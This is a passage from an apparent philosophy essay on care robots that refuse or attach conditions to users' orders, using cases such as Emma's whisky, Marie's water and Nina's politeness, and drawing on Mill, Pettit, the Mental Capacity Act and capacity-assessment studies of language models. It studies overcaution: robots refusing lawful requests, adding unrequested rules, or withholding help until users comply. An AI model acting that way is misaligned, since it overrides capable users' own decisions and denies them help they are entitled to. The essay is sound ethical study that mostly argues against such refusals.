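The reply depends on the difference between a general limit, which the user can know about before she gets the robot, and a judgement about her in particular. Nyam's arm stops at the same torque whoever is eating. The wheelchair in the example stops because of something in its rider's medical file, and would let another customer enter. Cornell's account helps explain why this matters, since a torque limit implies nothing about the patient's judgement. The patient can also plan around a limit she knows about, for instance by choosing a different machine.

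A general limit can still be paternalistic. Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, criticises the proposal that experts and other selected people should decide which social norms robots uphold. This could lead to robots enforcing norms that an authority has chosen for the users' own good. If a maker decided that none of its robots would carry alcohol because drinking is unhealthy, it would be overruling all its customers, even though it singled none of them out.

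It also matters whether the user knew about the limit. The buyer may have read the specifications but is often not the user, so Emma might discover the limit only when she first asks for whisky. Because Emma drinks, a clinic could even choose a model that never carries alcohol. The maker would have set that limit for all users, but the clinic would be using it to act on a judgement about her. An answer to the tool argument therefore requires that the user herself know about the limit and accept it.

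What the limit prevents may matter even more. Nyam's torque limit stops the robot from accidentally injuring a patient, for example by driving a spoon into her teeth. No patient wants that, so the limit helps the robot do what she is using it for. A ban on whisky prevents exactly what Emma is trying to do, so it would be an odd safety feature even if it were disclosed on the box.

The comparison with an arm is strongest for simple devices under direct control and gets weaker as robots do more of the work unattended. The button version of Nyam is close to a tool, since the patient starts every spoonful. A humanoid that plans its route, finds the bottle and decides how to hold it is more like an employee. For a humanoid, the claim that a refusal can violate autonomy therefore has to rest mainly on the arguments from omission and dependence.

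### The power to refuse

A robot that has never refused anything may still make its user less free. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that someone is unfree to the extent that another party can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of her interests and opinions. His central example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do as he likes for years, but the slave still depends on the master's permission and has good reason to watch the master's mood.

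According to this argument, an arbitrary power to interfere reduces a person's freedom even if nobody uses it. Withholding help from someone who relies on it can be a form of interference. A deployer who can change what a robot refuses to do, without consulting the user, has this power over everything she does through the robot, so she is less free from the day it arrives.

Pettit offers some support for the premise about withholding help. He thinks a pharmacist interferes with a customer by refusing, without good reason, to sell her a medicine she urgently needs. Whisky is not urgent medicine, but a robot with the power to refuse anything could also refuse requests for water and painkillers.

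A user may adapt to this power before the robot refuses anything. If Emma suspects that the clinic disapproves of sweets, she may stop asking for cake. The robot's log would then show a year without refusals and an apparently contented patient. A deployer who counted refusals to measure how much the robot restricts her would miss this.

One objection is that human carers have the same power. A home help can refuse any request because she is in a bad mood, and Emma cannot know this in advance. A robot with written rules is more predictable, so replacing her with a robot might even reduce the arbitrary power Emma is subject to.

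That is correct if the rules are fixed, known to Emma and open to challenge. Pettit accepts some powers to interfere. He thinks, for example, that laws need not make citizens unfree if the citizens control the lawmakers. But a deployer may be able to change a robot's rules overnight from another city. Emma can argue with the home help, who leaves at six anyway, whereas the robot is there at all hours and cannot change its own instructions.

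The argument is therefore more about who controls the rules than how often the robot refuses. Emma is freer with a robot that refuses ten things on a list she helped to write than with one that has refused nothing so far but whose deployer can add to the list without telling her. Slavkovik and colleagues recommend one remedy, a chain of command through which the user can override the robot's objection.

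### Harm to others and unlawful orders

All four arguments apply only when the order concerns something the user may decide for herself. Mill drew the classic boundary by allowing people to interfere with someone's liberty only to protect themselves or others from harm, which rules out paternalism. Coons and Weber quote the passage in *Introduction*, their opening chapter to a book on paternalism. Critics have long doubted that Mill, as a utilitarian, could justify an absolute ban on paternalism, since overruling people might sometimes do more good than harm. Someone who accepts this criticism can still treat harm to others as a separate reason for refusing an order.

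Few acts affect only the person who performs them. If Emma drinks and falls, a carer has to pick her up. If this were enough to make her drinking other people's business, hardly anything would be left for her to decide. Groll avoids this problem by asking why the other party is stepping in, instead of listing the acts that concern only one person. A designer can ask the same question about a rule. If the deployer would keep the whisky rule even if Emma's falls never troubled anyone else, the reason for the rule is not to protect the carer.

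The other person may also have consented to the harm. Suppose a visiting friend who drinks too much asks for a whisky, and Emma orders the robot to bring him a glass. The harm would fall on him rather than Emma, but it would be strange to say that the robot protects him from her by refusing. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which the state protects smokers by stopping manufacturers from making cigarettes. He calls this impure paternalism, because the state interferes with one group to protect another that has accepted the risk. The robot would likewise be paternalistic toward the friend if it refused.

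Unlawful orders raise a different issue, because an act can be illegal without harming anyone. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a passenger who needs to get to a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi does not comply, and the passenger forces it to turn. The U-turn might have put no one else at risk if the road was empty. Some laws are also paternalistic, such as a ban on swimming at a beach without lifeguards. If a robot refuses to help its user into the sea there, she may have a complaint against the legislature, but the deployer has only declined to break the law for her, without replacing her judgement with its own.

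### Hooker's condition that plans must be ethical

Hooker's principle of autonomy protects only ethical plans. It holds that it is unethical to choose a plan of action that one is rationally bound to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. For Hooker, a plan includes the conditions under which the person means to act. For example, a woman crossing a street to catch a bus plans to cross if no car is coming, so a bystander who drags her back from a car she hasn't seen is not acting against her plan.

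This explains why some refusals do not violate autonomy. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross a road when it is not safe. He wants to cross safely, so the robot does what he wants by staying put, even though it disobeys his order. Emma's case is different if she already knows what the whisky will do to her and wants it anyway.

The word "ethical" in the principle excludes plans whose reasons are incoherent. Hooker's example is a person who lies because it is convenient to deceive someone. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless, so the person cannot consistently treat convenience as a reason for lying. For Hooker, behaviour like this is not an exercise of agency, and preventing it does not compromise anyone's autonomy. However, the interference must be minimal, preventing only the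 unethical behaviour. Grabbing a mugger's arm is allowed, but tying up someone who is about to falsify a tax return is not, because that would also stop him from doing many ethical things.

The condition gives sensible results for orders that wrong other people, but it could permit too many refusals of orders that harm only the user. Hooker also holds that anyone who values happiness for its own sake is committed to promoting it for everyone. If this includes Emma's own future happiness, her order might be unethical, and the robot could refuse it without violating her autonomy. The robot could then refuse any foolish order on the same grounds, and the principle would protect only people who decide wisely. Restricting the condition to wrongs against others is safer and also keeps it close to Mill's boundary.

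### Four orders

Refusing Emma's order for whisky is the clearest case of a refusal that can violate autonomy. The main harm falls on her, buying and drinking whisky is lawful, and she depends on the robot to get it. If she has the capacity to decide and never agreed to the rule, a refusal for her own good wrongs her, though on Groll's view other considerations could still outweigh the wrong. The wrong would be less serious if she could easily have a bottle delivered, or if the robot carried no alcohol for anyone and she had accepted the robot on those terms.

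The arguments give a more mixed result when the chore is risky but lawful. Suppose a retired roofer with a bad hip orders his robot to hold the ladder while he clears the gutter. He can climb without it, so the argument from dependence is weaker than in Emma's case, and a refusal may mean that he goes up an unsteady ladder. The argument from omission still applies, because the deployer would be deciding for him whether a clean gutter is worth the risk. Mill thought one could stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge to make sure he knew about the damage. By the same reasoning, the robot could first tell the roofer that the ground under the ladder is soft. If the robot is too light to steady a ladder for anyone, its refusal reflects an ordinary safety limit rather than a judgment about him.

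Suppose a woman who cannot type orders her robot to write to a hundred strangers, posing as their bank, and ask for their passwords. She depends on the robot as completely as Emma does, and a refusal removes the option just as fully. But she has no claim to defraud people, and depending on the robot does not give her one. Her plan also fails Hooker's test, because phishing emails would fool nobody if everyone who wanted easy money sent them. The robot can refuse without violating her autonomy, as long as it refuses only this. If it refused to write any emails for her, she could no longer write to her sister, and the interference would not be minimal.

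In the last order, a man puts his neighbours at risk without intending any harm. He lives in a block of flats and tells his robot to stack boxes in the shared stairwell, which is the only way out in a fire. He may be happy to take that risk himself, but the family upstairs has not agreed to it. The robot should refuse to leave the boxes there, even though there will probably never be a fire, because the harm could be fatal and he can easily store them somewhere else. Some risk to the neighbours is not enough by itself to justify refusing, since plenty of acceptable orders, such as frying an egg, also carry some. The robot has no reason to refuse if he tells it to take the boxes down to the cellar.

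## Whose decision the robot should follow

Emma has ordered a whisky tonight, but her robot could follow other decisions instead. She may have told it last week to refuse her whisky. Her daughter may own the robot and object to drinking, and Emma's doctor has advised her to stop. The first question is whether Emma is able to make this decision at all, because if she isn't, somebody has to make it for her.

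### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism is the view that we may interfere with people for their own good only if they are acting involuntarily or without knowing the facts, or to find out whether they are. Hard paternalists think we may sometimes interfere even when people know exactly what they are doing.

The standard test comes from *On Liberty*, where Mill allows an officer to seize a man and turn him back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, nobody can warn the man because he speaks only Japanese. Once somebody had established that he knew of the danger, a soft paternalist would let him cross, even if he meant to kill himself, while a hard paternalist might still hold him back.

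Mill adds that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person at risk can judge whether to risk it, so other people should warn him but not stop him. He makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. This qualification fits Emma better, because a glass of whisky might harm her but is not certain to, and her doctor has already warned her. By Mill's rule the robot should bring it, unless her craving amounts to such a state.

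Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism into a principle for lawmakers. Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg concluded the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary. Under the same principle, a robot could pause to ask Emma whether she remembers taking a sleeping tablet at eight, then bring the whisky if she does and still wants it, but it would need another justification to refuse her all night.

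Arneson himself rejects the principle. In a later essay, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he credits Feinberg with the best available arguments against hard paternalism but contends that they fail. Feinberg thinks it is wrong to put a person's good above her right to choose. Arneson says that if it is not wrong, we should return to something like Mill's utilitarianism. A robot could then refuse a fully informed Emma whenever refusing would do more good than harm, but it is hard for a deployer to know when it would. Emma might sleep better without the whisky, or she might lie awake furious. A heavy drinker who stops abruptly can also become dangerously ill.

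A more modest view, which the encyclopedia calls weak paternalism, allows interference with people's means but not their ends. If Emma orders whisky to help her sleep but it always wakes her at three, the robot could refuse to serve it because it defeats her own aim. If she orders it because she likes whisky, she has made no mistake about means, so this view gives the robot no grounds to refuse.

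### The Mental Capacity Act

Nurses and carers need rules that they can apply on a ward, and in England and Wales they find them in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Capacity in this sense is the ability to make a particular decision at the time when it has to be made. The Act begins with five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that she lacks it.
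2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.
3. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she is unable to decide.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in her best interests.
5. Before doing so, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose as well in a way that restricts her rights and freedom less.

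A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. She can understand the information with the help of simple language or pictures, and retaining it for a short time can be enough. Her age, appearance or medical condition cannot establish incapacity by itself. *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* explains that her ability to make other decisions is also irrelevant, so Emma might be able to decide about a drink even if she can't manage her savings.

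These principles are useful here because they set out, more carefully than most philosophy does, when one person may put her judgement in place of another's, though they do not oblige a neighbour to pour Emma a whisky. By this standard, neither Emma's alcoholism nor the foolishness of her order is enough by itself to justify overriding her decision. A robot that refused to bring whisky until Emma proved she was thinking clearly would reverse the first principle.

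The Act also relies on someone being there to judge the person's capacity. It protects a carer from liability if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity and reasonably believes, when she acts, that the person does. A clinic that wrote a rule in March has not judged Emma's capacity on an evening in October. For the rule to depend on her capacity that evening, the robot would have to assess it or call someone who could.

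### Whether a robot could assess capacity

Language models can already produce plausible opinions on legal capacity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each case, each model chose one of four legal grounds for restricting the person's capacity, or no guardianship. The researchers compared these choices with the recommendations of hospital boards, each with a specialist in forensic medicine, a psychiatrist and a neurologist. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the boards in 86.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the three models.

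This result is less impressive than it looks. The boards had recommended guardianship for mental disorder in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.8%. The models were also given summaries that already contained specialists' diagnoses and examination findings, while Emma's robot would have little more than her voice and an order for whisky. The study was also about guardianship, which covers much of a person's life, rather than a single decision on one evening. Aydogan and colleagues think such systems should only support experts.

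*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three unmodified models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy, including six about the capacity to consent. The models agreed substantially with one another, with a kappa of 0.73, but hardly agreed with the panel, with kappas of 0, 0.14 and 0.32. After the researchers adjusted the models to match the panel, the values rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that doctors would give the same answer. An adjusted model also reflects the opinions of the doctors on its panel, and doctors differ. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for judging whether these patients can consent to treatment, so the treating physician has to decide, and judgements can vary widely.

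Even a fairly accurate robot would make most of its mistakes about people who have capacity. If one order in twenty comes from someone who lacks capacity for that decision, and the robot judges 86% of orders correctly in both groups, then out of 1,000 orders it would flag 43 of the 50 from people without capacity and 133 of the 950 from people with it. About three quarters of the flagged orders would come from people who could decide for themselves. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a software warning could not justify a refusal on its own. English courts decide disputes about capacity on the balance of probabilities, which requires a lack of capacity to be more likely than not, and only about a quarter of these flags would be correct.

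Robots are probably more useful for helping people decide. The Act's second principle calls for all practicable help, and a robot could read out a medicine label as often as needed, show a picture or suggest waiting until the user has slept. If it still detects something odd, such as the user believing it is 1974, it could ask a person to look into it.

### Addiction and dementia

An English court has considered the case of a man in much worse condition than Emma. 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) describes PB, a 52-year-old with alcohol-related brain damage, a personality disorder and a long history of serious alcohol misuse. After he became homeless, the local authority housed him in supported accommodation with a care package meant to keep him away from alcohol. He could not go out without an escort. The authority argued that he lacked the capacity to make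 decisions about his care and where he lived.

*Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection* reports that Mr Justice Hayden found that PB had capacity in *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020). In his guidance, Hayden accepted that the instinct to protect vulnerable people from catastrophic decisions is healthy and moral, but held that it must never override their right to make their own decisions when they have the capacity to do so. PB's case concerned his home and care, not a single drink, so it does not settle Emma's. But it makes it hard to argue that an alcoholic's decisions about his own life stop counting because he is an alcoholic.

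A craving could still affect whether Emma has the capacity to decide. Harrop-Griffiths (2020), in *Alcohol and capacity*, points out that PB's case raised the question of whether alcohol dependence is itself an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. If it is, it is still hard to tell whether Emma can use or weigh what she knows. She could recite every risk to her liver and still be unable to let it affect what she does. To an observer, she would look much like a woman who has weighed the risks and prefers the whisky. If she skips her drink on days when she takes a particular medicine, or before her grandchildren visit, that would be some evidence that she can weigh them.

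The disturbance can also be temporary, so Emma might have capacity when she orders her first glass of the evening and lack it by her sixth. A rule that the robot stops serving her after a certain number of drinks is therefore better justified than a rule against serving her any alcohol, especially if she helped to choose the number.

Other countries have different laws on when someone else may decide for an adult. Turkish law provides for guardianship of adults whose addiction to alcohol or drugs puts them or their families at risk of poverty and who therefore need continuous protection and care. A manufacturer selling the same robot in London and Ankara could not assume that one rule about addiction would suit both.

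Dementia gives stronger grounds for overriding an order. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) are generally critical of people who overrule disabled users. But they accept that good care can sometimes include it, and note that carers of people with dementia often have to intervene for safety. A man who orders his robot to light the gas stove because he believes his late wife is coming home for dinner has misunderstood the facts that matter most to the decision. Yet he may still be able to choose between tea and whisky, even if he forgets the choice ten minutes later.

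If he loses capacity, the Act requires the person who judges his best interests to consider his past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced his decision. That person must also encourage him to take part in the decision as far as he can. They cannot refuse him whisky merely because they disapprove of it. If he has enjoyed a small whisky every night for fifty years, that counts in favour of bringing him one.

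### Emma's earlier self

Suppose one morning, sober and after a bad night, Emma tells the robot to refuse if she asks for whisky after six, and to ignore her if she changes her mind. At seven that evening, she orders a whisky. Philosophers call an instruction like her morning one a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the Sirens.

If the robot refuses, it follows an instruction Emma gave. No clinic has substituted its judgement for hers, and she has given the kind of authorisation that Groll thinks a clinic would otherwise lack. She may also be protecting her ability to make decisions later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of paternalism according to which briefly restricting a person's autonomy can advance it in the long run, for example by keeping her from drugs that would destroy her mind. Another defence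 relies on what people would agree to if they knew their own weaknesses. For instance, we might accept compulsory seat belts because we know we undervalue future benefits. Emma has actually agreed, so her case does not depend on a hypothetical agreement.

But at seven o'clock she may be just as capable as she was that morning. Psychiatric advance directives, in which patients set out how they want to be treated during a future illness, are meant for periods when the illness has altered their ability to decide. The English test of best interests also considers past wishes, but it applies only to people who lack capacity. If Emma has capacity in the evening, she has simply changed her mind, as people are entitled to do. She may also have learned something since breakfast, such as that her brother has died or that an old friend is coming round with a cake.

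Mill argued that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all of it. A ban on whisky is far milder, but if Emma could never cancel it, the robot would be enforcing a decision she no longer controlled, and calling the decision hers would become less accurate as the years went by.

Someone else may also have influenced the commitment. Emma's daughter may have sat beside her while she dictated it, or a clinic may have made it a condition of getting the robot. The robot itself could have suggested the rule. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, which considers AI that would help patients draft their directives, recommends letting patients choose how much the AI takes part, including not at all. If the robot kept proposing abstinence until Emma agreed, the commitment would be a poor record of her wishes.

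A delay deals with much of this. Emma could cancel the rule whenever she liked, but the cancellation would take effect only the next morning. If she still wanted whisky then, the robot would bring it. The rule could also lapse after a month unless she renewed it. The delay would still frustrate a capable woman for one evening, which matters, but the frustration is small and she chose it herself. The case for holding her to the commitment is stronger if she is already drunk when she tries to cancel it. It would be much weaker if the commitment told the robot to take a glass out of her hand, because she would then be resisting force rather than just going without help.

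### Whether ownership matters

The Open Roboethics Initiative's 2015 poll about Emma also asked whether it matters who owns the robot. It included a second patient, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but Jack orders his care robot to bring him junk food.

Robohub reports that more than three quarters of the 325 responses favoured obeying the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned the robot. Fewer than half did if someone else owned it. The shift was mainly from "always" to "never". Almost half of those who wanted the robot always to obey a patient who owned it wanted it never to obey a patient who did not. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on ownership, respondents split evenly.

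The percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Respondents were readers who volunteered in answer to an online invitation, Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?*, and people who follow robot ethics may have unusual opinions about it. The same people also answered for both kinds of owner, and seeing the two together may have encouraged them to give different answers. Still, the even split suggests that some respondents let ownership affect their judgement of the cases but would not defend doing so as a principle.

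They would have had good reason to hesitate. One respondent wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property, which supports Emma if she bought the robot. But owning something doesn't entitle a person to run the life of whoever uses it. A hospital that lends a man a wheelchair can insist that he return it in good condition, but it has no say in whether he visits his brother. Ownership can justify rules that protect the robot or keep its owner out of legal trouble, but a rule that protects Emma from whisky needs some other basis.

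Respondents may have been using ownership as a clue to what the user had agreed to. A patient who accepts a hospital's robot to monitor her health has arguably also accepted some rules about her health, whereas nobody else sets terms for a robot she buys herself. If so, her agreement is what matters, and the deployer should find out whether she gave it. Another respondent proposed that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together, which would settle the question at the start.

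### A mother's rules and a son's robot

A robot that serves a whole household has to rank the people in it. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest to design a fetching robot for a simulated home. A single mother who works as a police officer lives there with her teenage daughter, a baby and a dog, and the daughter's college-aged boyfriend is also around. The house contains alcohol, confidential work documents and the mother's handgun. Seven teams attempted the challenge, but only one submitted a full solution.

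Their robot, JEEVES, acts as an extension of the mother and performs only tasks she would accept herself. It delivers an item to someone else only if the item's owner asks, refuses any delivery that would create a hazard, and brings no alcohol while the mother is out. If the boyfriend asks for a drink, the robot refuses unless the mother asks for it. It also will not bring chocolate for the baby while the dog is in the room.

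In this family, the arrangement is fairly easy to defend. The mother is responsible for the children, and the drink is presumably hers. But her authority over a teenager does not justify letting an adult daughter control what her father drinks. In Emma's home, the students' rules conflict. Emma may have the whisky delivered because she owns it, but the robot must reject the delivery if it counts as hazardous, which leaves the decision to whoever classifies the whisky.

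Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports other gaps that the competition's judges found. One asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision, so the capacity of the person whose rules the robot enforces can also be in doubt. Others wondered about a second adult who had bought the robot jointly with her. In an online poll of 172 people, about 43% thought the solution dealt effectively with the ethical problems, and about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions are always good.

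Relatives have much less authority to act on their concern when the user is an adult. Ghosh and colleagues imagine María, an older woman who has trouble with her memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away and worries about a second stroke, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself.

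Ghosh and colleagues think the robot would be paternalistic just by being there if Matthew imposed it on his mother, and again each time it alerted him without her consent. They want mother and son to decide together whether the robot is there and what it does. They leave open what should happen if the two cannot agree.

English law suggests that the decision is María's as long as she has capacity, and her poor memory does not prove that she lacks it. If she loses capacity, anyone deciding for her should consult Matthew about her best interests where practicable, because he is interested in her welfare, but his views are only part of what they must consider. Even if María has given him a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets him decide about her welfare, he can use it only when she lacks capacity or he reasonably believes that she does. While she has capacity, he can tell her how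 worried he is, and she may accept a robot that sends an alert only if she falls.

María's doctor is in a similar position. He knows far more than she does about the risk of a second stroke, and he should explain that risk to her. But how much privacy she should give up to reduce it is not a medical question.

### The moral avatar

If the user's own values should normally prevail, a designer could try to build them into the robot. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Catrin Misselhorn examines this idea under the name "moral avatar", a care system that represents or extends its user's moral character. One reason she gives for it is that no panel of ethicists has the authority to decide for everybody in need of care. She argues that we have a moral right to make our own moral decisions because, as the philosopher John Rawls held, even perfectly rational people can reasonably disagree about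 ethics.

Designers would first draw up a list of values that matter in care, starting from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which identifies what people need to be able to do and be to flourish, such as having bodily health and forming their own idea of a good life. Interviews with people who need care would make the list more specific. Each new user would then work through scenarios in which the values conflict. For example, she would decide how soon the robot should intervene if she has not moved for a while, and whether it should report her medical data to a hospital. The system would infer from her choices how she ranks the values and adjust the ranking as it learned more about her. She could override its decisions at any point.

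A user who cares most about being left alone would therefore get a less intrusive robot than one who worries about her heart. Misselhorn thinks that such a system might protect autonomy better than human carers or relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. Asking a person openly about scenarios also avoids secretly deducing her values from her behaviour, which could violate the privacy she cares about. The argument is conceptual and does not draw on a trial, and Misselhorn notes that robots able to do the whole job exist only as prototypes.

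A follower of Kant might object that people give up part of their dignity when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only in situations where the user cannot, and that training it requires the user to exercise moral judgement. She also argues against simply having users steer a robot remotely, because a robot under their direct control could not remind them to take a medicine they were about to forget. Some care ethicists reject autonomy as the guiding value because care always involves dependence. Misselhorn finds it patronising to dismiss people who need care when they say they want autonomy.

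The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) holds that only persons can act morally and bear responsibility. Misselhorn agrees that the avatar cannot bear responsibility, and she calls it a moral agent only in the sense that it processes moral information. But someone has to answer for its mistakes. If the avatar misreads María's ranking and fails to call for help after a fall, she should not take the blame just because it was supposed to follow her values.

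The avatar is less helpful with Emma's order. Suppose she ranked health above pleasure in every scenario and now asks for whisky. If the robot follows her profile, it refuses her based on her own values, which she might find more insulting than a refusal from the clinic. If it follows the order, the profile makes no difference. Misselhorn writes that users must be able to override decisions that do not fit their value profile, which might suggest that the profile takes precedence over an order, but she also insists that users can always interfere. If they can, the robot brings Emma the whisky, and the avatar mainly determines what the robot does when she has given no order. The avatar also could not hold her to a Ulysses contract unless she had agreed to suspend her right to override its decisions.

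Misselhorn intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Yet a user's profile might be most valuable after she has lost the capacity to decide for herself, because it would give carers a detailed record of what she used to care about. They would have to treat it as evidence rather than as orders, because her present feelings count as well. A woman who once ranked privacy above everything else may, with advanced dementia, be frightened whenever she is alone.

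## Pressure short of force: conditions, reminders, persuasion and reports

A robot that neither obeys its user nor blocks her way can still put pressure on her. Marie, the 78-year-old with leg ulcers, sends her robot to the kitchen for drinks, although her nurse wants her to walk there with it. In Bedaf and colleagues' full scenario, the robot also suggests several times a day that she walk with it to the window, and it reminds her to take her antibiotics and put her leg up. She is grateful for the reminder about the antibiotics, but the one about her leg irritates her, because she hardly ever forgets, and she sometimes lowers the leg so that her cat can sit on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving around more, she falsely says yes.

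The robot could remind Marie more often, make its help depend on her walking, or tell the nurse the truth. She would still decide whether to get up, but refusing would have drawbacks for her.

### What 122 people thought of Marie's robot

Bedaf and colleagues discussed the scenario with 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers (such as spouses and adult children) and 37 professional carers.

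Most of the older participants wanted the user to stay in control of her own life, and several said the robot should not override a decision just because other people disapproved of it. Some pointed out that people are free to smoke and to drink too much. The carers largely agreed but gave less weight to the decisions of people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals could imagine the robot refusing an order for safety reasons.

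Yet some of the older participants thought that Marie should cooperate with the robot because she had accepted it. One compared ignoring it to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. Some informal carers would have taken the robot away from a user who made poor use of it and given it to someone else. Bedaf and colleagues call the participants' answers inconsistent, but someone can be in control of her life and still have obligations under an agreement. A bigger problem is that the participants assumed Marie had made an agreement, although the scenario doesn't mention one.

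Some older people in Birmingham worried that if the robot refused to fetch water, Marie would go without and become dehydrated. Informal carers said she might be too ill to walk. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in and bring the drink. Once Marie knows this, she only has to wait, so refusal is a weak way of getting her to walk.

The main finding is that refusing promotes Marie's independence but reduces her autonomy, while a robot that always obeys may become a "wedge", widening the gap between what she can do and what she needs to do to live alone. Participants tended to prefer autonomy. However, the older groups never brought up independence, so they may not have thought much about how their preference could reduce it. Some professional carers had seen clients stop doing things for themselves once somebody was there to do them.

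The study has other weaknesses. Participants were partly self-selected, 79% were women, and all except the 21 in Birmingham had already taken part in the project that was developing the robot. Bedaf and colleagues still consider them representative of the general population, which is hard to accept. In some groups, one speaker dominated the discussion. Participants were also commenting on a fictional woman, and they might react differently if a robot refused to bring them water.

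### "I will bring it if you walk with me"

Suppose Marie's robot answers her next order for water by saying it will carry the drink if she comes along. This is conditional service, and whether it is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, which here is the robot's usual service. If the robot has fetched her water for months without conditions, she is now worse off than usual if she stays in her chair, which suggests a threat. If it has only ever carried drinks for her when she came along, it is just describing the help it provides.

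But the deployer decides what the robot normally does, so we also have to ask what Marie is entitled to. A clinic that supplied the robot to get her walking may owe her only help with carrying, but whoever has taken responsibility for her care also owes her enough to drink. The condition is therefore a threat if she has no other water, regardless of what the robot did before, but probably not if she has two full bottles beside her chair and wants a third.

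Whether a condition is coercive also depends on Marie's alternatives. She can walk to the kitchen on a good day but may be unable to when she has a fever, so the same sentence could be harmless one day and coercive the next. The robot could not tell the difference because, as one participant observed, it has no information on whether her leg hurts more than usual or whether she has a hangover. The simplest solution is to keep water within her reach at all times and attach the condition only to extras.

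Draper and Sorell (2014) strike a similar balance in *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*. They consider a robot that limits how often it fetches drinks for Marie, as long as she has a drink at hand. They compare this to physiotherapy, where patients accept some pain in order to recover. The comparison works only if Marie, like a physiotherapy patient, has agreed to the treatment and can end it.

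It also matters how closely the condition relates to the help. Walking to the kitchen is an ordinary part of getting a drink. But if the robot would not call Marie's sister until Marie had walked to the window, it would be using the sister as leverage. A deployer who allows unrelated conditions like this can put pressure on Marie through everything the robot does for her.

The most drastic condition is that Marie must cooperate or lose the robot. Draper, Sorell and colleagues argue in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that this "falls short of coercion" if the goals are reasonable and the user understood them in advance. She may refuse to continue, and the provider may then take the robot back. They compare her to someone who accepts a car on the condition that she gives her neighbours lifts.

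This argument is convincing if Marie could manage without the robot, but much weaker if she would otherwise have to move into a care home. An informal carer in Bedaf and colleagues' study suggested that users sign an agreement to accept a robot instead of going into care. If Marie signed to avoid going into care, she may have understood the terms and still had no reasonable alternative.

If the provider takes the robot back once Marie has recovered, she also has a reason to recover slowly. Draper and colleagues suggest dividing the robot's functions among several simpler devices, which would give users more choice. Marie could then return the device that prompts her to walk and keep the one that brings her water.

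### The car that would not start

American drivers had a similar experience with their cars. For the 1974 model year, federal regulators required most new cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The condition was easy to meet and could save the driver's life, but many drivers hated it. A heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and some drivers kept the belt fastened behind their backs to get around the interlock. In October 1974 Congress barred the regulators from requiring interlocks, or any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

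The repeal shows how unpopular conditional service can be, even when the condition takes two seconds to meet. It does not show that the interlock wronged anyone, and voters later accepted state laws that fined people for not wearing belts. But a fine still lets a driver break the rule when she has to. If she is escaping a fire, she can drive off without a belt and contest the fine later, whereas the interlock would have made her fasten it first. A robot that withholds water until Marie stands up is similarly inflexible, and standing up may take her far longer than fastening a belt.

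The interlock also applied equally to every driver, while a condition based on Marie's medical file implies a judgement about her. Drivers could bypass the interlock with a buckle, but Marie would find it harder to fool a robot that can detect whether she is walking, so a badly chosen condition would do more damage.

### Help in exchange for politeness

Draper and Sorell's paper is mainly about Nina, a 70-year-old who has become irritable since a stroke. She shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Her robot withholds help if she asks sharply or doesn't say please and thank you. This infuriates Nina, and she insists that somebody reprogram the robot.

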